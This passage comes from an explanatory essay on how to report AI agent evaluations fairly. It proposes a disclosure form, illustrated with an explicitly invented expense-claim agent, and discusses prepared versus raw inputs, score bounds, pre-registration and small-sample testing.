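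This would have helped with SWE-Bench Pro. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the overall result of its audit but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate old scores on the sound tasks. Private tests are even harder to check. OpenAI reported 73.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 on an internal engineering benchmark without disclosing what was in it.

A score on the cleaner part corrects for broken tasks, which can make a good agent look bad. But a company that wants to use the agent on its own untidy requests also needs a score on cases with less preparation than the benchmark provides. Ganhotra's list of contents doesn't include such a score.

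### A short disclosure form

The form below draws on these guidelines and on the experiments that removed human help. No standards body has adopted it. The right-hand column describes an invented company testing an agent that approves, rejects or queries employees' expense claims. The correct answer for each claim is the accounts department's final decision.

| What to report | Invented example |
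|---|---|
| Cases considered, kept and removed, with reasons | 500 claims from March. Kept 400. Removed 70 with blurred or cut-off receipts and 30 that mixed several trips |
| Who prepared the inputs, and for how long | Two accounts clerks spent 40 hours in total cropping photographs and typing in missing dates |
| Facts and steps supplied | A two-page summary of the 60-page expenses policy, and a fixed order for checking each claim |
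| Scaffold changes made for this test | One engineer spent 16 hours adding a currency check after failures on 60 practice claims, none of them in the test |
| Score on prepared inputs | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Score on raw inputs, or bounds if nobody ran them | 26 of 50 (52%), on a random sample of all 500 claims as employees submitted them, with the full policy and no checking order |
| Human interventions during the run | A clerk logged the agent back in 12 times during the prepared test and twice during the raw one, and answered no questions |

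The score of 90 per cent does not account for the clerks' 40 hours of work, which is six minutes for each of the 400 claims. If a clerk needs ten minutes to process a claim without the agent, the agent saves at most four minutes per claim, and less if someone has to check its decisions.

If the company had skipped the raw test, it could have calculated bounds by counting the 100 removed claims as all wrong, then as all right. The agent would have been right on between 360 and 460 of the 500 claims, or 72 to 92 per cent. But these bounds assume that the clerks would have prepared the removed claims too. They don't limit how far the score could fall when the agent receives untouched photographs and has to read the whole policy, and in the example it falls to 52 per cent, well below the 72 per cent minimum. A team that reports bounds should therefore say what human preparation the bounds still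 assume.

Both tests used the scaffold with the currency check, so both scores describe the company's whole system, not the model alone.

### Objections to fuller reporting

The form consists mostly of counts, hours and scores, so evaluators can complete most of it without publishing private data such as a hospital's rejected scans or a company's employee receipts. The hospital can run the raw test on its own computers. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks or, if that is impossible, the test settings and the method of review. Reports still need care, because an entry such as "removed one patient with a very rare disease" could identify someone. Outsiders also have to trust the figures unless an independent auditor can inspect the data.

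End-to-end tests are expensive, and their results can be hard to repeat. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, and had lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep the prepared test for comparing models and to save a copy of the raw inputs where possible. They should still report the raw score, because a buyer learns more from an uncertain estimate of 52 per cent on the relevant job than from a precise 90 per cent on a different one.

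Publishing more scores also gives a company more to choose from in its advertising. Medicine addresses this problem by making researchers commit to their plans in advance. STARD 2015 added study hypotheses to its checklist because the lack of one may invite "spin", and it also requires authors to say where readers can find the study's registration and protocol. An AI company could name its main score before the test and always publish the raw score beside it.

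Disclosure alone might not be enough. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept reporting coding scores while noting possible memorisation in footnotes. A sales team can still quote the score without the footnote. Journals, leaderboards and large customers have more influence because they can refuse scores submitted without the reporting form, much as *Radiology* made STARD compulsory.

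Testing on prepared inputs is sometimes right, such as for a hospital whose radiologists always select the slices, or for a weather model that starts from an analysis. STARD-AI requires authors to state the intended user and the expertise that user needs. The evaluator should also name the people or software that will prepare the inputs in ordinary use, and make sure that nobody who prepares the test inputs knows the answers. A radiologist who has read the biopsy result, for example, would be picking slices with information that won't be available for future patients.

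### What to run when only a small sample is possible

When resources are short, Zhu and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of flaws from a sample and reporting the uncertainty. The same approach works for preparation, but the sample should come from everything the team collected, including what it later discarded. In the invented study, the company randomly drew 40 of the 400 kept claims and 10 of the 100 removed ones. The agent got 24 of the 40 and 2 of the 10 right, which gives the 26 out of 50 on the form. The true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 65 per cent, so even this small test rules out 90 per cent.

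Running 50 claims once each is better than running 10 claims five times each, because claims differ and repeating a few shows little about the rest. Dividing the 50 runs among five levels of help would also be a mistake, because with only ten runs per level, each score would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The two conditions worth running first are all the help people normally supply and no help.

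The company already has results with preparation for the 40 kept claims in the sample. Suppose the agent got 36 of them right with preparation and 24 without. It got 23 right both ways, 13 only with preparation, 1 only without, and 3 neither way. Preparation added 30 percentage points on these claims, give or take about 16. The 13 claims the agent got right only with preparation are the ones to study.

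The team can rerun those 13 claims with only the cleaned photographs restored, then only the policy summary, then only the checking order. It should also rerun them with no help, because the agent may have failed some of them by bad luck. The four conditions require 52 more runs in total. The results show which help matters, but they aren't a fair estimate of the agent's overall accuracy, because the team chose claims that the agent had failed.

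A team that can't do 50 raw runs should still do ten. If the agent fails all ten randomly chosen cases, its true success rate is very unlikely to be above 26 per cent, whatever it scored on the prepared ones.
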